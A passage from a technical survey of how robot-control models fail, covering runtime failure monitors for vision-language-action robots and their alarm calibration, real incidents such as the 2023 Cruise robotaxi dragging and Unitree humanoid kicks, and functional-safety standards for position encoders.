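A monitor that reads only commands needs no access to the model's internals. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, recorded the commands from three simulated robot-control models and calculated several measures of each run, including the share of moments at which a joint's command reversed direction, the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and how often the commands broke a speed limit. Gupta then tested how well each measure separated failed runs from successful ones.

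| Measure | AUROC, VQ-BeT | AUROC, ACT | AUROC, Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block across a flat surface, and ACT used two arms with 14 joints to pass a cube from one arm to the other. Reversals worked for all three, probably because a model that keeps changing direction is making no progress. Jerk worked best for VQ-BeT, which picks its motions from a learned set and jumps between them, but was useless for Diffusion Policy, whose motions are smooth even when they are wrong.

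Speed violations were a weak predictor of task failure, even though speed checks are, according to Gupta, the most common safety mechanism in the code that runs such models. With Diffusion Policy, runs with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, because successful runs included larger and more confident motions. This is a reason not to use speed violations to predict task failure, but it doesn't justify removing the limits, which are meant to reduce the force of a collision near people and do so whether or not the task succeeds. Enforcing the limits lowered success rates by one to six percentage points. None of these drops was statistically clear, though the largest was based on only 50 runs with the limits and 50 without.

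None of the three models takes a language instruction, and Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0. The measures cover whole runs, so they give no warning time, and some of the reversals may have come after the task had already failed. A more basic limit is that this kind of monitor cannot detect a body fault, such as a locked joint, until the model reacts to the missing motion and stops sending smooth commands.

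### Comparing the command with the motion

*Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, presents a monitor called FAR that does check the body, but only at the gripper. The robot's VLA model runs on a distant server, so the arm may still be carrying out an old action chunk when something goes wrong. FAR uses the queue of upcoming motions to determine whether the gripper should be closed, then compares this with the gripper's motor load and finger position. If the fingers have closed completely with almost no load on the motor, the gripper is probably empty.

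If FAR detects an empty grasp or a slip, it discards the queued motions, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk based on the robot's current state. In the thesis's tests, a person interfered according to a script to make the gripper miss. FAR raised the success rate from 32% to 100% with π0.5 and from 40% to 82% with SmolVLA, a smaller model. FAR uses sensors that the arm already had and leaves the model unchanged, so it seems an easy way to address the failure in which π0 carried an empty gripper to its goal.

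These success rates do not measure FAR's hit rate or false-alarm rate, because a false alarm may cause only a needless retry. The check also cannot distinguish a person's finger from a cup, which makes relying on it around people dangerous. A gripper closed on either one has a gap between its own fingers and a load on its motor.

*CAPABLE* (2026) extends the comparison to all seven joints of an arm. A small network takes each joint's recent history of commands and responses and estimates how much of a commanded motion the joint can still produce. Like J-PARC's fault encoder, the network is used to correct the motion of an unchanged VLA model, but its estimate could also trigger an alarm. If a shoulder joint starts to produce only 60% of each commanded motion, a program can detect that before the task fails.

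This comparison would miss a constant encoder offset, for the same reason that J-PARC would. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a check that could help, which tests whether the camera images, the changes in body state and the planned motions are consistent with each other. A camera image showing the hand 2 cm from where the joint readings place it is the kind of second source needed under estimation theory, provided the check is precise enough to detect a 2 cm difference.

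### Setting an alarm threshold from past runs

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. Within the failed runs, a probe of the model's activity separated the moments just before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of moments in ordinary runs scored below it, but because each run has many moments, the monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per ordinary run. Some of these warnings may have been right, since OpenVLA often fails with clear images too, but an operator would struggle to use an alarm that goes off about three times per task.

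Conformal calibration avoids this problem by setting the threshold on whole runs. In its simplest form, an engineer collects n successful runs that the monitor was not trained on, notes the highest warning score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 peaks. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, which is an advantage over the chi-squared threshold for residuals.

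A lower false-alarm rate requires more successful runs, because if k is larger than n, no past run has a high enough score to set the threshold. A 10% rate needs at least nine successful runs, a 5% rate needs 19 and a 0.1% rate needs 999.

SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes over time:

threshold at time t = average score of successful runs at time t + margin at time t

The margins are wide enough that a fraction 1 − α of successful runs should stay below the threshold throughout. This allows for scores that normally rise during a task.

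### When the robot changes after calibration

Conformal calibration on successful runs keeps false alarms within a chosen rate only if the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new body fault breaks this assumption because it changes every later run. If a worn gripper raises the warning scores even when the robot completes its tasks, false alarms will exceed the chosen rate. The fault might also leave the scores unchanged, in which case the monitor won't detect it. Even when the runs are exchangeable, this calibration doesn't limit missed faults, because it uses no information about the scores of failed runs.

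When *SAFE* calibrated its monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. Jadhav and colleagues changed the conditions during simulated work, for example by dimming the lights, moving the camera or simulating wear on the robot. They simulated wear by cutting the friction of the gripper's fingers to a tenth or less of normal, which the images do not show, or by making the arm carry out only 70% of each command. In these tests, SAFE's threshold, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, produced rates between 8% and 23%, depending on the group of tasks.

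One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. It scored the monitors with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For π0 on a real arm in changed surroundings, the added runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. However, an alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the added runs helped SAFE beat this constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77. An engineer could add runs with body faults in the same way, but only for faults that someone has anticipated.

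Jadhav and colleagues instead update the monitor after each run. Their system adjusts the last layer of the monitor's network according to whether the task succeeded. It adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful runs. The threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.045 if the run triggered an alarm and falls by 0.005 if it didn't. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

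In simulation, the learning monitor kept false alarms between 8% and 9% overall, although they rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. In a replay of 434 recorded runs of real arms, the task and the model's version changed without notice. After the change, the learning monitor had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for a monitor that stayed fixed.

Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a change, and the learning monitor did not reach 0.71 until runs 21 to 30. These real-robot tests changed the software and the task, so they are indirect evidence about hardware. But if a body fault followed the same pattern, the monitor would barely beat guessing during the first ten faulty runs.

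### When faults are rare

Most tests of monitors include many failures, but a well-maintained robot might have a body fault in only one run in 1,000. At that rate, the earlier example of a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate looks much worse. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs have a fault, and the monitor detects 90 of them.
- 99,900 runs are healthy, and the monitor raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

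Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 1.8%. An operator who gets 55 false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore them. The detector in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, with an 80% detection rate and a 2.0% false alarm rate, would do only slightly better at this fault rate, with just under 4% of its alarms correct.

The 90% monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration would need more than 1,100 successful runs to set a threshold with that rate, and a repair or a new gripper could make those runs obsolete.

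Running a second test after each alarm is more practical. If that test had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were independent, 81 real faults and about 250 false alarms would trigger both tests, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be right. Independence is hard to achieve if both tests use the same encoder. The first response to an alarm can also be mild, such as slowing the arm for a second while software compares the camera image with the joint angles. That delay is short enough to accept 5,000 times in 100,000 runs.

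### Harmless failures and dangerous successes

SAFE, the π0.5 detectors and the command monitor all predict whether a task will fail, not whether someone will be hurt. Dropping a sponge, for example, is a harmless failure. If a robot puts a cup on the right shelf but hits someone with its elbow on the way, that run would count as a success in the training data. Training on such labels would not teach a monitor to give the collision a high score.

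Updating the monitor during deployment could make this worse. If Jadhav and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm when the elbow struck, but the cup still reached the shelf, the system would count the alarm as false and raise its threshold. Labelling runs by contact and force as well as task success would avoid this, but the robot would need sensors that detect the contact.

Monitors that compare commands with motion are more relevant to safety because they respond to how the body behaves, whether or not the task succeeds. They still do not measure danger, since an arm can hit someone in the face while following its commands perfectly, and a joint that has lost a tenth of its strength may be harmless at low speed. The momentum observer partly addresses this by estimating outside forces from motor torque.

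### What happens after an alarm

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitored whether an arm was heading out of a permitted region. They first trained a function B, called a barrier, on 20 healthy runs of each task. B is small in ordinary positions and at least 1 outside the region, and it should not rise on average while the robot works normally. At each step, the monitor updates a number M, which starts at 1:

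new M = old M × (1 + λ × (new B − old B))

The monitor sets λ from earlier steps, as a gambler sets a stake. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever turning one coin into ten. Similarly, if B does not rise on average, M reaches 10 in at most 10% of runs, however long each run lasts. An alarm at M = 10 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and the threshold needs no calibration runs. This limit is not guaranteed if the barrier is wrong for the healthy robot.

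The team tested this with π0.5 on three simulated tasks. In some runs they rotated the arm's commands by 90 to 180 degrees, and in one case they also suppressed small movements. In other runs they pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. An alarm triggered a protective stop, which set the motion command to zero and locked the joints. Without the stop, the arm left the permitted region in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The table shows the effect of the stop at three thresholds.

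| Threshold on M | Faulty runs with an alarm | Runs that left the region despite the stop | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts near 4 and rises to 10 | 137 | 19 | 2.6 seconds |
| Always 10 | 131 | 40 | 3.2 seconds |
| Starts near 550 and falls to 10 | 63 | 65 | 2.5 seconds |

The median warning covers only runs in which the alarm came before the arm left the region. Some faults moved the arm out in less than two seconds, before M had grown enough to trigger the alarm. The lowest threshold therefore prevented the most exits, but it has a weaker guarantee, with a theoretical limit on false alarms of about 27%. None of the three thresholds caused a false alarm in 30 healthy runs, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of several per cent.

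With the lowest threshold, stopping the arm reduced completed tasks only from 12 to 10 of the 180 faulty runs, because the faulty arm rarely succeeded anyway. Both losses occurred with the 10-newton push, which never moved the arm out of the region but set off the alarm in half of its runs.

Cao and colleagues also used a few stopped runs to repair the fault. Software measured how the hand had moved in response to each command and adjusted later commands to compensate. The repaired robot left the region once in 180 runs and completed 101 tasks.

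These are the clearest results so far on stopping a faulty robot, but the test conditions were favourable. A command rotated by 90 degrees is a large fault, and the monitor received the true joint angles and object positions from the simulator. On a real arm it would receive estimates, so a mis-set encoder could corrupt the barrier's input. The tests also had no person in the region, and an arm can hit someone while staying inside the region. A real robot would also need a certified stop function, and locking the joints could trap a hand that the arm was already pressing on a table.

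In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, the robot backs up and tries again after an alarm. Across 30,000 simulated runs with three VLA models, only 29 runs failed without an alarm. On average, the first alarm came between 11% and 22% of the way through the allowed time, leaving plenty of time for another attempt. Early alarms matter because Jo and colleagues found that models recover less often the longer a joint fault lasts. But so few missed failures don't show that the alarms were necessary, since a monitor that interrupted every run would miss none. Backing up is also a poor response when a person has stepped into the space behind the arm.

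## What incident reports show

Researchers tested most of these monitors on faults they had chosen, in simulators that recorded the robot's true state. After a real accident, an investigator has to work out what the software had estimated and whether it was wrong, which requires access to recorded data. Few robot accidents have had both an investigator and accessible data, and the best-documented one involved a car.

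### A robotaxi with a person beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their reports.

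| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software classes this as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins at perhaps 32 km/h because her body is resisting the taxi's motion |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
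| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

She had in fact hit the front bumper. The software diagnosed the impact from the objects it was tracking just before it. It had last correctly identified her 0.3 seconds before the collision. By then she was so close that the taxi's body largely hid her from its laser scanners.

The taxi classed the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. It waited a twentieth of a second before moving off. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was dragging the pedestrian.

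This was a body-state mismatch about contact, because the software had no record of the person the taxi was touching. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A camera on the taxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. No program used this second source of evidence to check whether the taxi could safely move.

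### The check that stopped the taxi

The taxi dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, and could have gone as far as 30 metres. It stopped early because its software flagged a wheel speed sensor as failed. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software did this because one wheel was spinning on her leg and so turned at a different speed from the others.

Comparing the wheels with one another is a simple residual test, and here it detected a real disagreement and ended the motion. The diagnosis was wrong, though, because the sensor was correctly measuring a wheel that had lost its grip.

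The wrong diagnosis mattered because slowing down gently is a reasonable response to a failed sensor but not to a trapped person. Koopman notes that Exponent's report describes an "immediate stop" in one place but shows in another that the degraded mode brings the taxi gradually to a halt. The stop took three seconds, whereas braking at half the acceleration of gravity would have stopped the taxi from 12 km/h in about 0.7 seconds.

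The early stop also depended on luck, because the wheels might all have turned at the same speed if the pedestrian had been lying between them. A design that tolerates sensor faults better could have made things worse. The driverless racing car described earlier discards whichever sensor differs most from the others and keeps driving. In the taxi, that rule could have discarded the one wheel speed affected by the person.

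The recent collision should have changed the diagnosis. Suppose, using invented rates, a wheel speed sensor fails by chance once in 10,000 hours and one in 50 collisions with a pedestrian leaves somebody under the car. The chance of the sensor failing by coincidence in the ten seconds after an impact would be about one in 3.6 million, so a trapped person would be 72,000 times as likely. A collision can also break the sensor, but even if one in 100 did, a trapped person would still be twice as likely. The real rates would have to be very different to justify treating the reading as a routine fault.

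Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. Waiting briefly for remote staff would also have helped here, since they could see and hear what had happened.

### What Cruise first told people

Cruise paid for the investigation, and Exponent's public report is partly redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the most favourable light possible. That is good reason to doubt passages that excuse the company, but less reason to doubt the misclassified impact or the wheel slip, which embarrass Cruise.

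The early public accounts were much less reliable. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's communications staff did not know about the dragging when they drafted a statement for journalists that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact. Cruise's press release, issued about three and a half hours after the crash, did not mention the second movement or the dragging. An engineer told colleagues about both at 3:45 that morning, and a few hours later senior leaders decided not to change the press release. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, but included it in a third on 2 November.

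Cruise's first press release described a taxi that braked for a pedestrian but couldn't stop in time. The body-state mismatch became public because the taxi had recorded its wheel speeds and camera images, and because regulators, journalists and investigators kept asking for more information. Most accounts of humanoid accidents are like that press release, short statements with no data behind them.

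### A lander with a negative height

The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016, and its inquiry board reported the cause the following year. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure. The software treated the motion as a steady turn at the maximum measurable rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth, so its orientation estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down. A radar then measured the distance to the ground along its beams, and the software converted this into height using the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of an angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so the calculated height was below the surface of Mars. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial estimate had failed for five seconds, but the designers had programmed the software to use the radar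 anyway because landing was impossible without it. The software did not check whether the height was plausible. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for about three seconds and then fell from a height of roughly 3.7 km. Cruise's taxi could respond to a failed check by stopping, but a falling lander or a robot in the middle of a step cannot.

### Two H1 robots on tethers

The evidence on humanoids is much thinner. Much of it comes from a public incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) says the monitor tracks incidents reported in mainstream media each day. Software writes the monitor's summaries, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official views. Because each entry summarises press coverage, a claim can look well supported when many outlets have copied it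 from one social media post.

A video that spread in May 2025 showed a tethered H1, a full-sized humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, flailing its arms and legs beside its testers. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) says that the robot "attacked" an engineer and knocked over the computer controlling it, and that only a complete power shutdown stopped it. It attributes the motion to badly tuned rebalancing algorithms.

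If that explanation is right, "attacked" is the wrong word. The robot may also have estimated its body state correctly. If the stiffness in a joint's control rule is set too high, the joint can overshoot its target, correct too hard and overshoot again, even when its sensors measure every angle perfectly. A tether can also pull on the trunk with a force that the balance software doesn't account for. Bad tuning, an unexpected force and a faulty sensor could all produce similar flailing.

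A second H1 thrashed in July 2025 while hanging from a crane. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), the crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed technicians. Its handler said the robot's feet had been off the ground while it ran a full-body policy, a learned program that coordinates all the joints to keep the robot balanced.

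This is the most useful explanation among the humanoid cases because it names a specific condition that engineers could reproduce. It also fits the theory, since software that wrongly assumes the feet are planted can respond to its own errors with motions that cause new ones. But the handler's statement is compatible with two different failures:

- The software may have registered the feet as planted when they were hanging free. That would be a body-state mismatch.
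- The software may have had an accurate estimate, but the policy had never been trained on a hanging robot. Its commands would then be unsuitable even though the estimate was right.

A recording of the estimated foot contacts and the commanded joint angles would distinguish the two failures. The first requires better contact sensing, and the second requires a rule that prevents the policy from starting until the feet carry the robot's weight. No known public engineering report establishes the cause for either H1, so the balance software is a plausible but unconfirmed cause in both cases.

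### The kick in Shaoxing

One of the least certain reports comes closest to attributing an incident to a sensor fault. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a humanoid in Shaoxing, China, kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand during a routine test on 7 September 2026. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, reports that the developers, whom it does not name, blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor.

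Other outlets disagree on basic facts. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) credits the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says it was supposed to mimic human movements. Ζώταλη's *Κίνα* (2026), in the Greek edition of HuffPost, calls it a Unitree robot, reports that the kick sent the engineer's mobile phone flying, not a remote control, and gives no cause. The date is uncertain too, because 7 September is also the date of the social media post that RT reproduces, and the video may be older.

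The accounts of who made the robot may be compatible, because a laboratory could own a Unitree robot and run its own software on it. The stated cause is a bigger problem, because the developer blamed "either the feedback or the sensor" and confirmed neither. A miscalibrated sensor would cause a body-state mismatch, but "feedback" could mean almost anything in the control loop, including a delay, a lost connection or bad tuning.

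The robot may instead have correctly performed a trained kick at the wrong moment, perhaps after a wrong command. Ζώταλη describes repeated spins and kicks at the start of a movement test. Unitree's humanoids perform martial arts at public shows, and a robot built to mimic people may have kicks among its trained motions. A wrong estimate of the trunk's lean seems more likely to cause a stumble or a hasty step than a series of spinning kicks, although a video can't rule out such an error.

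Whatever the cause, a person's reflexes prevented an injury. The robot's first kick knocked an object out of the engineer's hand. If that object was the remote control and had the stop button on it, the engineer lost the quickest way to prevent the second kick.

### Why a video of a kick proves little

A video shows how a robot moved but not what its software commanded or estimated, so a kick seen on video could come from a faulty sensor or from a robot that was working correctly.

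In the worst injury among these humanoid cases, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a museum in Hubei, and she lost four teeth (OECD, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, 2026). The museum's operator reached a settlement with the family. The OECD summary describes no sensing fault, and the injury can be explained without one, because a robot that performs a high kick exactly as programmed will hit a child standing in the way.

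In June 2026, a humanoid robot at a public show in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the robot was performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers, and nobody has established the exact cause. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), which apparently covers the same event, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If they were right, this was a failure to keep people out of the robot's reach or to detect them there, and better joint sensors would not have helped.

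Other incidents can also be explained without a wrong estimate. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* covers a viral video of a kick by a robot that was copying a man in a motion-capture suit. The person who posted the video said that the robot followed the man's movements with a slight delay. If so, the kick was a delayed copy of the man's own movement.

In February 2026, a Unitree G1 robot kicked a man in the nose while it was trying to get up. Futurism quotes a post saying this happened because the robot's training rewarded standing up again by any means. The poster claims to work for Booster Robotics, a rival company, so he may know the technology well but also has an interest in criticising Unitree. His explanation is plausible and doesn't involve a sensor fault. A policy with an accurate estimate of where its legs are can still kick someone if its training never penalised hitting people.

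Some explanations are too vague to show whether a body-state estimation error was involved. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes an H1 robot's lunge at a festival-goer in Tianjin in February 2025 to "a programming or sensor error", which could describe most robot failures. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes a dancing robot's unexpected hug of a student in Xi'an to signal interference from drones, which could corrupt a command without affecting the body-state estimate.

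Falls are no easier to interpret. The Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October 2026, and that the company had not commented by publication. The robot may have misestimated its rotation in the air, landed on a leg that was already cracked, or attempted a flip that its motors could not complete. Counting such a fall as an estimation failure would mean treating a guess about its cause as data.

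Videos also misrepresent how often different failures occur. People are more likely to share a video of a kick that sends a phone flying than one of an arm that stops 2 cm short of a cup, even though the short reach is a clearer sign of a bad joint reading.

### What injury records leave out

Official records avoid some of this bias because employers have to report serious injuries whether or not anyone filmed them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collects reports when a worker is admitted to hospital, loses an eye or has an amputation. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mostly broken legs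 and feet.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary robots can seriously hurt people, but they provide little information about estimation errors. If one in 20 of the accidents began with a faulty position reading, that would be about four of the 77 cases. An employer who knew only that an arm had moved and crushed somebody's hand would describe those cases in the same words as the rest.

The descriptions in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" can be brief. One reads "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm", and another reads "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". A keyword search can therefore include deaths that no robot caused, and it will miss accidents that the employer described without the word "robot".

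Even a more detailed report can leave it unclear whether a sensing error caused an accident. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's description of a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head. A search for "robot" and "sensor" would return this case, but the account contains no finding that position sensing failed. The robot may simply have been repeating its normal cycle when the worker entered its area.

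Investigators have the same difficulty finding cases to study. The CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that Washington State's programme finds robot injuries through keyword searches of state injury data and reports from field inspectors. These are sensible ways to find accidents involving robots, but they can't identify the ones that began with a bad encoder unless somebody examined the encoder and recorded the result.

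Some injuries go unrecorded or are recorded with almost no detail. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, California's investigators found 36 injuries missing from Tesla's required filings for 2018. The report also describes a robot injury at Tesla's Texas factory in November 2021, which the company's compliance report recorded as a "laceration, cut, open wound", a description that omits the robot's motion. Workplace records also leave out members of the public. A child kicked by a robot at a museum in the United States would not appear in OSHA's severe injury reports, because she is not an employee.

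When a manufacturer explains an accident, the cause may be mundane. Another report in the AI Incident Database concerns "Little Chubby", a Chinese household robot that smashed into a glass wall at an exhibition. Chinese media called it the country's first case of a robot injuring a person. The maker said a staff member had pressed the wrong button while automatic obstacle avoidance was switched off. The company had a product to protect, but its explanation is more specific than "a programming or sensor error".

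None of these injury records lists a faulty position sensor as the cause of unexpected motion. This is weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because the records would probably look similar even if the accidents were fairly common.

### How many had a language model in control

No report describes a language model controlling any of these machines. Cruise's taxi used machine learning to predict where the pedestrian would walk, but Koopman's analysis does not describe a language model. Schiaparelli followed a programmed landing sequence. The full-body policy that the H1's handler described does not need to process language.

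None of the humanoids is known to have been controlled by a language model, but the true number is uncertain because nobody has said what software some of them were running. The dates make a high number unlikely. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2026 that the company had achieved fully autonomous robot fighting only in the previous one or two months (Global Times, *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*, 2026). Even that system uses what Wang calls a world model, which makes decisions directly from visual input. The kicks of 2025 and early 2026 probably came from preset routines, remote control or learned balance policies.

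Incident data can't show whether putting a language model in charge of a robot makes accidents from body-state errors more or less likely. They can't give an accident rate for other robots either, because the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database count events but not the hours that robots worked safely. Even a complete record would have to cover many hours to show that such accidents are rare. If 1,000 robots driven by language models each worked 1,000 hours near people without an injury from a body-state error, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would cause 600 injuries a year.

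The Cruise crash is still relevant to these robots because the error began below the level at which a language model would work. If a language-model planner had been driving the taxi and had received two lines of text, one reporting a side impact and the other a failed wheel speed sensor, pulling over would have been a sensible decision. A more capable planner might have checked why a wheel sensor had failed seconds after a collision, or requested the left camera's image, but only if the taxi had stayed still long enough.

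## What safety standards require of a robot's position sensing

Engineers cannot tell from accident records how often a bad position reading hurts somebody, but they can guard against bad readings without knowing this. In industrial machinery, they assume that any part may fail and design the machine to stop when one does. They call this approach functional safety.

### Safety functions and performance levels

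A safety function is a job that part of a machine must keep doing to prevent harm, such as holding an arm below 250 millimetres a second while a technician works beside it. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for these functions, grades them from performance level a to level e, the most demanding. The grade depends partly on how often the function may fail dangerously, which means it stops protecting people while the machine keeps running. DGUV's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, gives the range for level d as one dangerous failure per million hours to one per ten million hours.

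In a fleet of 100 arms that each work 2,000 hours a year, a given level d function would therefore fail once every 5 to 50 years. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because harm also requires a person within reach and a motion that the function should have prevented.

ISO 13849-1 also defines categories of system structure. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the design must detect the fault whenever reasonably possible. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, either of which can stop the machine alone.

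Two channels are of limited use if nothing reveals the first failure. Suppose each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours, which is too often for a single channel to reach level d. If the channels are independent and nobody checks them, the chance that both have failed after 10,000 hours is about 1%, and the machine may have looked normal throughout. If comparing the channels reveals the first failure within seconds, the other channel is very unlikely to fail before then.

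ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. The 2011 edition required level d and category 3 for almost every safety function. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and gives each function its own default. The protective stop and the speed limit of 250 millimetres a second default to level d. The emergency stop defaults to level c, probably because it only backs up other protection and depends on someone pressing a button in time.

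The new edition also relaxes the rules for very weak robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) states that level b is enough for an arm with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres a second.

ISO 10218 no longer requires every design to tolerate a single fault. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists three ways to comply. The first two require fault tolerance. The third requires a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 per ten million hours, or about one failure every 2.3 million hours. A designer might therefore be able to use a single channel if its parts are reliable enough.

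### Two encoders on one joint

DGUV's guide shows what level d means for an encoder that monitors the speed of a shaft. Many encoders output the sine and cosine of the shaft's angle as separate signals. The squares of these signals add up to 1 at every angle, so the motor drive can detect many electrical faults by checking the sum. For example, if the cosine signal drops to zero at 30 degrees, the sum is 0.25.

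The check fails if the encoder comes loose from the motor shaft. The encoder then stands still and produces valid signals for a constant angle, so the drive calculates a speed of zero while the joint turns. The machine may also keep working normally, because modern drives can sometimes run a motor without using its encoder, according to DGUV.

A second encoder lets the safety controller detect a loose one. Suppose a shoulder turns at 0.5 radians a second, so that a hand 0.8 m away moves at 0.4 m/s, above the limit of 0.25 m/s. The loose encoder shows no motion, while the second shows 0.5 radians a second. The controller stops the arm when their positions differ by more than a set tolerance. If that tolerance is 0.01 radians, the difference reaches it after 0.02 seconds, by which time the hand has moved 8 mm.

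If the two encoders disagree, the controller can stop a fixed arm without working out which one is right, because stopping is safe in either case. A robot that has to keep moving needs a third source to identify the correct reading.

Two encoders on the same mounting can come loose together. DGUV's guide therefore requires either a design in which no single fault affects both encoders dangerously, or evidence that at least one encoder's mounting is strong enough to rule out the mounting's failure. Designers who rely on a single ordinary encoder always need that evidence. Heidenhain's *Functional safety* describes commercial encoders designed for safety functions, which supply two independent position values for a safety controller to compare. These encoders also test their own monitoring regularly, because a broken check looks the same from outside as one that has found no fault.

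None of this would reliably catch the mis-set shoulder encoder from the earlier example. If a technician zeroes both encoders against the same wrong mark, their readings will agree. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has rules for safety settings, and Hartmann and colleagues give checksums as an example of how to verify them. A checksum can show that nobody has changed a setting since its approval, but not that the approved value matches the arm.

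A constant offset in position readings has little effect on a limit on joint speed, but it shifts any limit on where the arm may go. The cross-check also covers only the readings that the safety controller uses, not a VLA model's separate copy of the body state.

### How far away a person must be

An arm without a fence can slow down or stop when a person comes near, a method called speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives a formula for the distance that the robot must keep:

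Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

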